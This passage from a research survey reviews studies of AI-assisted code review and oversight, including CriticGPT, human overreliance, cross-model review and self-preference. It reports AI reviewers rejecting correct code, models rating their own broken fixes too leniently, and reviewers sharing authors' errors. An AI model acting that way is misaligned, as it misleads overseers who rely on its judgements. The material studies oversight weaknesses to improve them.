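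Assisted participants also gave the model's own summaries lower marks, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 for unassisted participants. Their marks were probably more accurate, since they had seen more real faults, but there were no correct marks to check them against. Saunders and colleagues first tried having participants compare answers, which would have tested judgement more directly, but found that task harder to work with. Even with help, participants missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

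### How OpenAI trained a critic for code

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. They paid contractors to add a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and then describe it as if they had caught it in review. In one example, a function should return several separate lists but returns the same list several times, so changing one changes them all. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors tried them on an existing critic and looked for ones it missed at least once in three attempts.

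Planting bugs made the critiques easier to rate. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether a critique had missed something. They agreed more often when they had a description of a real bug to look for.

Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. They scored each critique on its overall quality and on whether it caught the bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or raised trivial ones. A second model was trained to predict the overall rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that this model would rank highly.

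On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, a critic trained this way raised fewer false alarms than ordinary ChatGPT but could also be less thorough. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure to adjust that balance. It makes the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it, in four versions. It keeps the best two, extends each with another quotation and comment, and continues for four rounds. From the 28 critiques that this produces, it picks the one with the highest score:

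score = predicted rating + λ × number of passages quoted

The value of λ sets how strongly the procedure favours longer critiques. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five comments has a predicted rating of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the short critique scores 1.2 and the long one 0.9, so the procedure picks the short one. If λ is 0.3, the scores are 1.6 and 1.9, and it picks the long one. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would help human raters most.

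### Results on planted and natural bugs

For comparison, contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters who didn't know where each critique came from preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also lacked knowledge of some Python libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

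CriticGPT had an advantage on planted bugs because most of its training data contained them. So McAleese and colleagues also tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' critiques in 62.8% of these comparisons. These bugs are more realistic than planted ones but easier for people to find, since a person had already found every one. The test leaves out natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for finding.

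CriticGPT checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, another contractor looked at the answer and the critique together, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted critiques that were wrong.

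### What OpenAI's 60% compares

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people who get help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Readers could easily take this to mean that people with help found more bugs or judged the code correctly more often.

The figure comes from comparing two written critiques of the same code. One contractor wrote a critique alone, and another edited a critique from CriticGPT. A third contractor rated both without knowing how either was written. Raters preferred the assisted critique 60.4% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% would have meant no difference.

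McAleese and colleagues give three such comparisons for the natural bugs:

| Critique | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone | Contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone | ChatGPT alone | 62.7% |

OpenAI's announcement also gives a figure of 63%, but for the comparison with ChatGPT, not the comparison with contractors reported in the paper's summary.

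### What the human added

When raters compared critiques with those of unassisted contractors, they preferred the assisted contractors' critiques about as often as CriticGPT's own. The critiques contractors wrote with CriticGPT were more thorough than those they wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the critiques people wrote unaided.

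The contractors' edits explain this pattern. The contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and mostly left them unchanged or deleted them. They added their own comments less often. So they mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, which can remove false alarms but can't find bugs that CriticGPT missed.

Having a person filter the critic's comments is still useful, since false alarms waste the time of whoever has to fix the code. But the filtering becomes less reliable once the critic knows more than the person. A contractor who doesn't know a Python library may delete a correct comment about it, or keep an invented one. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

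People who maintain a project might add more than these contractors did. The contractors were reviewing short answers to other people's questions, so they had no special knowledge of what the code was for. A developer at the shop might remember the lawyers' seven-year rule, which no critic could find. But a change to a real project may involve many files, and a person who can't read them all has to accept more of a critique without checking it. CriticGPT couldn't look through a project's files, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program. OpenAI's later reviewer writes comments on real pull requests, where both problems arise.

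### Picking the correct program

McAleese and colleagues also tested decisions directly, because a more thorough critique doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without being able to run either solution.

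The critiques made no significant difference. Contractors did much worse on the harder problems, so there was plenty of room for improvement. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic had too little computing time for the task. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to solve such hard problems, but sampled only one critique of each solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so a stronger one might have helped.

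This result is a strong reason not to treat the 60% as evidence of better oversight, because a reviewer ultimately has to accept or reject the code. Experiments on other kinds of work often have the opposite weakness. Recchia and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* that these experiments usually check whether a judge reached the right verdict, but seldom whether the judge found the actual flaw.

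### Professional developers with and without an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 experienced developers small programs to review, from 75 to 528 lines long. The programs contained 48 planted faults, including logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match what the code did. Developers reviewed some programs with no help and others starting from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4 at the time.

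In a further condition, the researchers listed every planted fault themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase the list, and told developers that it was an automatic review. This imitated a future AI reviewer that misses none of the planted faults and raises no false alarms. Each condition had 24 reviews:

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
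| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues but no more of the planted faults. ChatGPT had already found 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers added few of their own. In one program, ChatGPT missed that the code used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal. Two outside developers rated the planted faults as more severe than the extra issues ChatGPT raised.

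Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, on average. That doesn't prove overreliance, because many of those issues were real, if minor. ChatGPT's influence was clearer in where developers looked. Each developer commented on a similar amount of code in every condition, but those who started from ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the lines it had pointed out, while those who worked alone chose more varied places. Two developers who start from the same AI review will probably miss more of the same faults, so adding the second developer helps less.

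The AI review didn't save time either. Assisted reviews took longer on average, even when every comment was correct, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Their confidence hardly changed. By contrast, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes studies of people writing code, in which those with an AI assistant tended to produce less secure code yet feel more confident that it was secure.

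In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), Tufano and colleagues found that developers caught the same share of planted faults whether or not they started from an AI review. They estimate that ChatGPT's review left the odds of finding a planted fault almost unchanged, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to double, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. They acknowledge that they may have had too few participants. The paper goes too far in describing the experiment as showing that starting from an AI review is counterproductive.

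GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model would probably find more than 42% of such faults. The review that listed every planted fault is a better guide to how much a strong AI reviewer would help people, and it led them to report nearly all the faults. But that review had no omissions or false claims for them to catch, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice the few serious faults that a very good reviewer misses.

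The programs weren't AI-written, though this may matter less than it seems. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) planted faults in code that people had written before ChatGPT existed, labelled parts of it as the work of a made-up AI tool, and tracked reviewers' eyes. The label led reviewers to spend more time on the code but didn't change how they scrutinized it.

### AI first, or AI on request

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code before they look at an AI review. This wouldn't save time, because they would still have to read the AI's comments, but it would keep those comments from narrowing their search. The risk varies between comments. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, which Tufano and colleagues describe, seeing existing comments helped reviewers find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

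Developers may want the AI's view at the start of a review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that researchers from Chalmers University of Technology ran at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's real pull requests with an assistant that could search the code and read the request behind each change. The assistant started with a summary and a list of possible problems for one pull request, and responded only when the reviewer asked something for the other. The researchers chose the second version partly because of Tufano's finding that an AI review narrows attention.

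Participants generally preferred to have the AI go first, especially on large pull requests or unfamiliar code. Some said that when they already knew the code well, they would rather ask the AI questions. One worried that the AI's suggestions would influence where they looked: "I feel like maybe I could miss something else". The same participant suggested having the AI summarize the change first, then looking for problems themselves before asking the AI whether there were any more.

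Aðalsteinsson and colleagues observed the sessions and interviewed participants but didn't measure how many faults they found or how long they took, so the study can't show which version makes people better reviewers. The results do suggest that developers who can choose will often pick the order that Tufano and colleagues advise against. Summaries particularly appeal to people who don't know the code, who are also the least able to notice what a summary leaves out.

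One participant thought the assistant would most help colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. Even a review that narrows their attention could be an improvement, because they weren't looking at much of the code anyway. Tufano's experiment doesn't cover this case, because its unaided developers spent 42 minutes on a small program, far longer than reviewers spend on many pull requests.

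### When the AI's verdict is wrong

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know when the AI is wrong and how people would have done without it. Both are easier to establish in fact-checking than in code review. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

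Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of them, while people working alone were right about 69.3% on average. Showing people the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong. Across all 280 sentences, it did not significantly improve accuracy.

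People did better when they saw only the search results and quotations. Their accuracy was 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and 64.0% on those it had misjudged, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. This was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Another group saw two opposing arguments, as in a short debate. The arguments neither helped nor misled this group, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

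The participants knew that the assistant could be wrong, because the instructions warned them in several places. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a possible reason they relied on it anyway: a person who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might defer to the AI.

An AI reviewer's comment on code usually combines a verdict with an explanation, and that combination misled people here. In the shop, the comment could instead start with the request that returned a stranger's invoice and let the developer decide what it means. But many complaints about code can't be demonstrated this way, and checking a fact online is a different skill from reading a program.

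Help also became less useful as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, significantly lowered it. If code reviewers follow the same pattern, a tool that helps new team members could make experienced ones less accurate.

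People in this study clearly improved on the AI alone, unlike CriticGPT's contractors. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI decided only the sentences it was confident about and people with access to its quotations decided the rest by majority vote. A company could divide code review the same way, sending people only the changes its AI reviewer is unsure about. This depends on the AI reviewer being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. If it misread "past invoices" as the agent did and confidently approved the change, the mistake would never reach a person.

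People can also become more confident in a wrong answer while trying to check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants answers from GPT-4 and told them the model was usually, but not always, right. Participants then researched the answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

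In a separate study of 192 people, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that would be hard for non-specialists and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. An AI reviewer could similarly give the best case for and against merging a change, although participants in this study didn't judge code.

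Recchia and colleagues also question why people did so well with a model's help in Bowman's experiment, described in the previous section. In Bowman's data on exam questions, they found that participants were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. Participants may have gained partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody notices a mistake by the model. It also works less well as models improve, because there are fewer questions that only the person can answer.

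A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarize, covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. By this pattern, the shop's developers would help most with rules that only they know, and least with the technical bugs that AI reviewers find more reliably.

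Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed reviewers of AI-written pull requests, call for controlled and field studies of overreliance and fatigue among such reviewers, especially less experienced ones. They also want researchers to test which kinds of evidence improve a review, including test records, explanations of the author's choices, and reviews by other AI systems.

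## Experiments with models: should the reviewer be a different model?

Different models miss somewhat different faults, but the measured benefit of having a different model review the code is small, and the studies behind it are weak. In one experiment, review by a different model raised the share of working programs by 18 percentage points but lowered it by 9 points when the two models swapped roles, apparently because one was the better programmer. A model also judges its own code better in a fresh session.

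### Blind spots, ability or a fresh start

A second model might help because it tends to miss different things. If Claude often leaves out the check for who owns an invoice and GPT rarely does, GPT will catch faults that another Claude session would miss. But the second model might also help because it is more capable, and would catch more faults in anyone's code. Or the benefit may come from using a new session rather than a different model, since a cross-model reviewer normally starts without the conversation that led to the code.

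Each explanation leads to different advice. If blind spots matter most, developers should use a reviewing model from another company. If ability matters most, they should use the best model they have, even if it also wrote the code. If a fresh start matters most, they can keep the same model and open a new session.

Researchers can separate the effect of blind spots from the effect of ability by having two models each write code and then review both sets. If only ability matters, the same model will be the better reviewer of both sets. If blind spots matter enough, the better reviewer of each set will be the model that didn't write it.

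### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran in Codex. The tasks were 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming competition problems with hidden tests. One model wrote a program. A reviewer, which couldn't run any code, then received the problem and the draft and had to return either the draft unchanged or a corrected version.

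| Author | Reviewer | Final programs that passed | Broken drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

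Claude was the better reviewer of both sets, as the ability explanation predicts. The best mixed pair, in which Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, didn't beat Claude writing alone and cost about twice as much. On these problems, a developer with access to both models would do best to have Claude write the code without a review.

Most of the improvement in Codex's drafts didn't require a second model. Codex's review of its own drafts produced 15 more working programs, and Claude's review produced 21 more. The difference of six is weak evidence for using Claude as the reviewer. Xiang and colleagues' significance test counts only the tasks on which two pipelines get different results, so a difference of six could be significant only if Claude's review had produced the working program on all of those tasks.

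Some of the fixes didn't require the reviewer to find a bug. In one case, Claude just removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading Codex's program. Xiang and colleagues describe only a few fixes individually, so it isn't clear how many were like this.

They recommend having Claude review Codex and not the other way round. This advice has some statistical support, since Claude's review significantly improved Codex's drafts and Codex's review significantly worsened Claude's. But when they compared the two mixed pipelines directly, the difference in pass rates (89.7% against 82.8%) was not significant.

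### When review breaks working code

Whether a review helps depends on how good the drafts already are. If p is the share of drafts that work, f the share of broken drafts that the reviewer fixes, and b the share of working drafts that it breaks, then

change in pass rate = f × (1 − p) − b × p

When Claude reviewed Codex, this came to 0.788 × 0.284 − 0.060 × 0.716, or a gain of 18 points. When Codex reviewed Claude, it came to 0.300 × 0.086 − 0.123 × 0.914, or a loss of 9 points.

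As authoring models improve, reviewers have fewer broken drafts to fix and more working ones to break. If Claude kept fixing and breaking drafts at the rates it did with Codex's, its reviews would stop helping once about 93% of drafts worked. The real limit is probably lower, because the faults that remain in a good author's drafts tend to be harder to fix. Each reviewer fixed only three of Claude's ten broken drafts. A review step that a team added when its agents were weaker could therefore start doing harm as they improve, unless the reviewer also causes fewer regressions.

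In one regression, Claude had correctly tracked the median of a moving range of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. Xiang and colleagues suspect, from the cases they read, that helpful reviews tend to repair one detail while harmful ones rewrite the program, but they didn't count rewrites.

The instructions may have encouraged the reviewer to rewrite the draft, because it had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and always had to output a full program. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs changing.

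Most AI reviewers on pull requests post comments instead of replacing the code, so a person or the agent that wrote the code can reject a bad suggestion. The experiment is closer to how teams like Lopopolo's work, where agents revise code until their AI reviewers approve it. It doesn't show whether a person would have noticed that Codex's rewrites were worse. Codex's review changed the outcome on 16 of Claude's programs and made it worse on 13 of them, so a person who accepted every suggestion would have made more programs worse than better.

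### Reviewers that reject correct code

AI reviewers often find fault with correct code even when nobody asks them to rewrite it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to judge whether each program met the requirement without running it. Each model did this under three sets of instructions: answer only yes or no, answer and explain, or answer, explain and propose a fix for anything it rejected.

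In the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o, the most extreme of the three commercial models, rejected 184 correct programs (35.9%) when it answered only yes or no, and 451 (87.9%) when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. The stricter instructions nearly eliminated its wrongful approvals of faulty programs, of which there had been 19. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate for correct programs rose much less, from 58.5% to 62.3%.

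A reviewer lets fewer faulty programs through when asked to explain its verdict. But asking it to fix whatever is wrong also suggests that something is wrong, which may lead it to reject correct programs. In 48.2% of the 4,190 wrongful rejections that came with reasons, the reviewer claimed that the program's logic was mistaken, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain.

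These models are old, and newer ones may reject correct code much less often. The study also treats a benchmark's reference program as correct, so a few rejections may have been reasonable objections to an ambiguous task. Still, Codex's damage to Claude's drafts shows that a 2026 model can make similar mistakes.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* proposes catching wrongful rejections by having a program test both the original code and the reviewer's fix.

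### A vendor's test on real pull requests

Greptile, a company that sells an AI reviewer, ran a test with the same two models on real code, and the result looks more favourable to the idea of blind spots. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, describes 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex. Each product reviewed all of them three times. Caridad then used a language model to match the comments against a list of verified bugs and calculated recall for the serious ones:

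| Author | Recall, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewing | Recall, GPT-5.5 reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

The figures don't fully support the title. GPT found more of the bugs in Claude's code (62.0%) than in Codex's (50.5%). But Claude also found more of the bugs in its own code (60.0%) than in Codex's (53.7%), although Caridad writes that both models find more bugs in the other's code. The bugs in Claude's pull requests may have been easier to find, since both reviewers found more of them.

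The table supports the narrower claim that, on each set of pull requests, the model that hadn't written the code did slightly better. Blind spots would produce this pattern. The other model's average advantage over the two sets is 2.6 points.

An advantage this small could be due to chance, and Caridad gives no margins of error. The two sets contain about 1,500 verified comments in total, and only the serious bugs count towards recall. Even with 750 bugs in each set, each recall figure would have a standard error of nearly two points. Caridad also identified which model wrote some of the code only from branch names and titles, so he may have credited the wrong model in some cases.

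Caridad argues that a model tends to miss the types of bug it most often introduces. In six of the eight categories, the model that introduced more of a type of bug than the other model was also worse at finding it. For example, missing behaviour was more common in Claude's code than in Codex's, and GPT was better at finding it (69.0% against Claude's 63.3%). But Claude was still fairly good at finding missing behaviour, the type of bug it introduced most, and had higher recall in only one other category.

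The instructions seem to have mattered more than the model. GPT initially posted one or two comments per review and had very low recall. It often identified a real bug in its reasoning but left it out of the final review. After Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments, its recall recovered. He doesn't report precision, so it is unclear how many of the additional comments were false alarms.

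Greptile has since built an experimental feature that sends code to a different model from the one that wrote it, so the company has a commercial interest in the finding. However, Caridad publishes enough detail for readers to check the title's claim against the numbers. The test would be much more informative if independent researchers repeated it with a list of bugs that didn't depend on what earlier reviewers had noticed and developers had voted on.

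### Two reviews from one model or from two

Developers can also use both models. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* tests whether reviews by two different models find more errors than two reviews by the same model. He reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 from his earlier experiment, with their 150 planted errors, and added three outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash is the cheapest and least capable of the three.

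Two fresh Claude sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session together found 56.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, and on its own it seems a good argument for mixing models.

But two GPT-5.4 sessions did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work for which Song had complete results, the two GPT sessions found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference was not statistically significant, with an uncertainty range from a 2-percentage-point advantage for the two GPT sessions to a 10-point advantage for the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer for this material, in which case replacing one Claude session with GPT would help even if the two models had identical blind spots.

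There is some sign that Claude and GPT-5.4 miss different errors. On average, two Claude sessions shared 52.2% of their combined finds, compared with 46.1% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session. But the two models are still far from independent. In the sessions behind the headline figure, they found 56 and 64 errors separately and 85 together. By the calculation in the theory section, independent reviewers with those rates would have found about 96 together. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

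Only ten of the 30 pieces of work are code, and Claude, the model that wrote them, did best at reviewing those ten. It scored 40.7% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4, which found slightly more of the errors but raised more false alarms. On technical documents, every other model beat Claude. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and ten programs are too few to establish which model reviews code best. Still, the overall result depends heavily on material that isn't code.

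About 9% of outside reviewers' false alarms seem to reflect gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, most often because it reported that a real feature or tool didn't exist. The author's model would be unlikely to make this mistake. A developer can usually settle such a comment by looking up the feature, but an agent that acts on comments automatically might remove working code.

Song discloses that the Claude reviews survive only as files that a Claude session wrote up afterwards, without the original output. In the run he discarded, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not be genuine review output. He regards the remaining Claude records as unverified.

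Two other problems could have favoured GPT-5.4. It ran in a tool that can read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. He can't rule out that it had access to the answers, although none of its reports mentions them. Also, all the material was in Korean, but in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English. The matching program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have failed to count some errors that Claude found.

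Song also checked his main result on public data from an older experiment, with 649 faulty answers by language models. In that data, a mixed pair of reviewers found 0.5 points more than two reviews by one model, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The older experiment differs from his in several ways, so he concludes that it neither confirms nor contradicts his result.

### How repeated runs can mislead

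A reviewer may find many more faults in one run than in the next. Song's three fresh Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors. The headline comparison uses the first run of each model, and this combination gives the highest result for both the mixed pair and the Claude pair. In other combinations, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and the Claude pair found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

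Some researchers sensibly respond to this variation by running each test several times, but they can then easily overstate how much evidence they have. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how this happened in a study of an AI review system that used Codex to look for logic faults and Gemini to look for security faults. Kwon tested the system on eight files with planted defects, three times each.

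The system found the defect in 14 of 24 runs with one pass over the code, and in 22 of 24 with two passes. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017).

The runs were not independent, because three attempts at the same file usually gave the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and review method, the defect turned up in all three runs or in none. Kwon therefore compared whole files. Two passes did better on five files and equally well on the other three. If the number of passes made no difference, each of those five files would be equally likely to favour either method, so the chance of all five going the same way is

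p = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625

This is no longer below the threshold. Kwon calculates that a convincing test would need between 12 and 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs on the same eight files wouldn't help.

Even the difference between 14 and 22 came mostly from luck in the first pass. Two versions of the system used the same first-pass instructions, but one found the defect in 15 runs and the other in 20. In the version that ended at 22, the second pass added only two of those.

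Kwon compared two passes with one, which doesn't show whether the reviewer should be a different model. A related comparison comes closer to showing this. It used two versions of the system, one in which each model saw the other's list of faults before its second pass and one in which it didn't. The models found the defect in 18 of 24 runs when they saw the list and 22 when they didn't, and this difference wasn't significant either. Kwon had expected the exchange of lists to help and withdrew the claim.

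Xiang's experiment avoids the statistical error because it used 116 separate problems, and Song's tests avoid it because they compare 30 pieces of work rather than individual sessions. But Xiang and colleagues report only one result for each problem and pairing, so their study doesn't show how much the pass rates vary between runs.

### Judging code in the conversation that produced it

The best evidence about fresh sessions comes from an experiment that kept the code the same and changed only how the model saw it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix real bugs from open-source projects and then rate how likely their fixes were to be correct. Each project's own tests determined whether a fix worked. The model rated the fix in the same reply that contained it, in its next turn, or in a new conversation that presented the fix as something a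 user had pasted in.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.99 for ratings given in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. The model would therefore rate the broken fix higher in about 11 of 100 such pairs in the same reply, compared with about one in a new conversation.

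The drop occurred mainly because models rated their own broken fixes too highly. Their ratings of working fixes rose less. If a developer asks "is this right?" at the end of a session, the answer is therefore most likely to be too favorable when the code is wrong. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably remove the bias.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure code in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the code was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation. Moving the code to a new session will therefore probably help, but hiding the author's name from an AI reviewer is unlikely to help much.

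The bias also largely disappeared when someone else had written the code in the model's part of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 at separating GPT-5's working fixes from its broken ones, even when the conversation made the fixes look like Claude's own. Companies that test a self-reviewing agent on a standard set of other people's code could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own. Khullar and colleagues found similar leniency when models judged whether their own actions were risky, which suggests the problem extends beyond code review.

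Song's result seems to conflict with Khullar's, because his fresh sessions did no better than a first review in the original conversation. But the two studies measured different things. Khullar's models gave a rating, which can drift upwards without the model overlooking anything specific, while Song's had to list faults. Song's fresh sessions also did not include the original request, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of starting fresh. Khullar's experiment is the better test of context because it compares the same code under different conditions, but its tasks were short, and a long working session may affect a model differently.

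In Xiang's study, even the same-model reviewers received the draft in a new prompt, so Codex's gain of 15 programs from reviewing its own drafts may come from the fresh start, from a second attempt at the problem, or from both. Separating these effects would require another condition in which Codex reviewed its draft in the original conversation.

### Whether models favour their own work

If models prefer their own code even in a fresh session, that would be another reason to choose a different model as the reviewer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this preference partly on programs from LiveCodeBench. Favouritism was strongest for programs that the judging model, when asked, recognized as its own, at 1.88 on a measure where 1 means no favouritism.

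Such measurements can count uncertainty as favouritism. A model tends to write wrong answers to problems it finds hard, and it will also be unsure when it judges answers to those problems. It may then approve its own wrong answer because it is unsure, just as it would approve another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and compared how each judge treated its own answers with how it treated similar answers by other models. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the previously reported results were no longer statistically significant.

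A small bias remained. But if most of the apparent favouritism is uncertainty about hard problems, replacing the reviewer with an equally capable model won't remove much of it, because the other model will probably be unsure about many of the same problems. This objection applies less to Khullar's result, because the same model judged the same fix each time and only the fix's place in the conversation changed.

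### How often models make the same mistakes

The value of using a different model as the reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this with exam-style questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Their data include 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

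Choosing a model from another company reduced this agreement only slightly. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the difference was about 7 percentage points. Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistakes more often. The best models from two leading developers, which a company would most like to use as reviewers, may therefore be among the most alike.

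Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models by comparing their answers with the judge's own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever it had made a mistake itself. Codex may have broken so many of Claude's working programs for a similar reason, since a reviewer that can't solve a problem may not recognize a correct solution to it.

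Agreement between models has to be corrected for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure of this form:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The paper's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident the models are.

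With this measure, the paper found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. All nine judges showed this tendency. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a model by Meta as 67% correct, although the Meta model was more accurate. So a reviewer can share the author's mistakes even if it is a different model.

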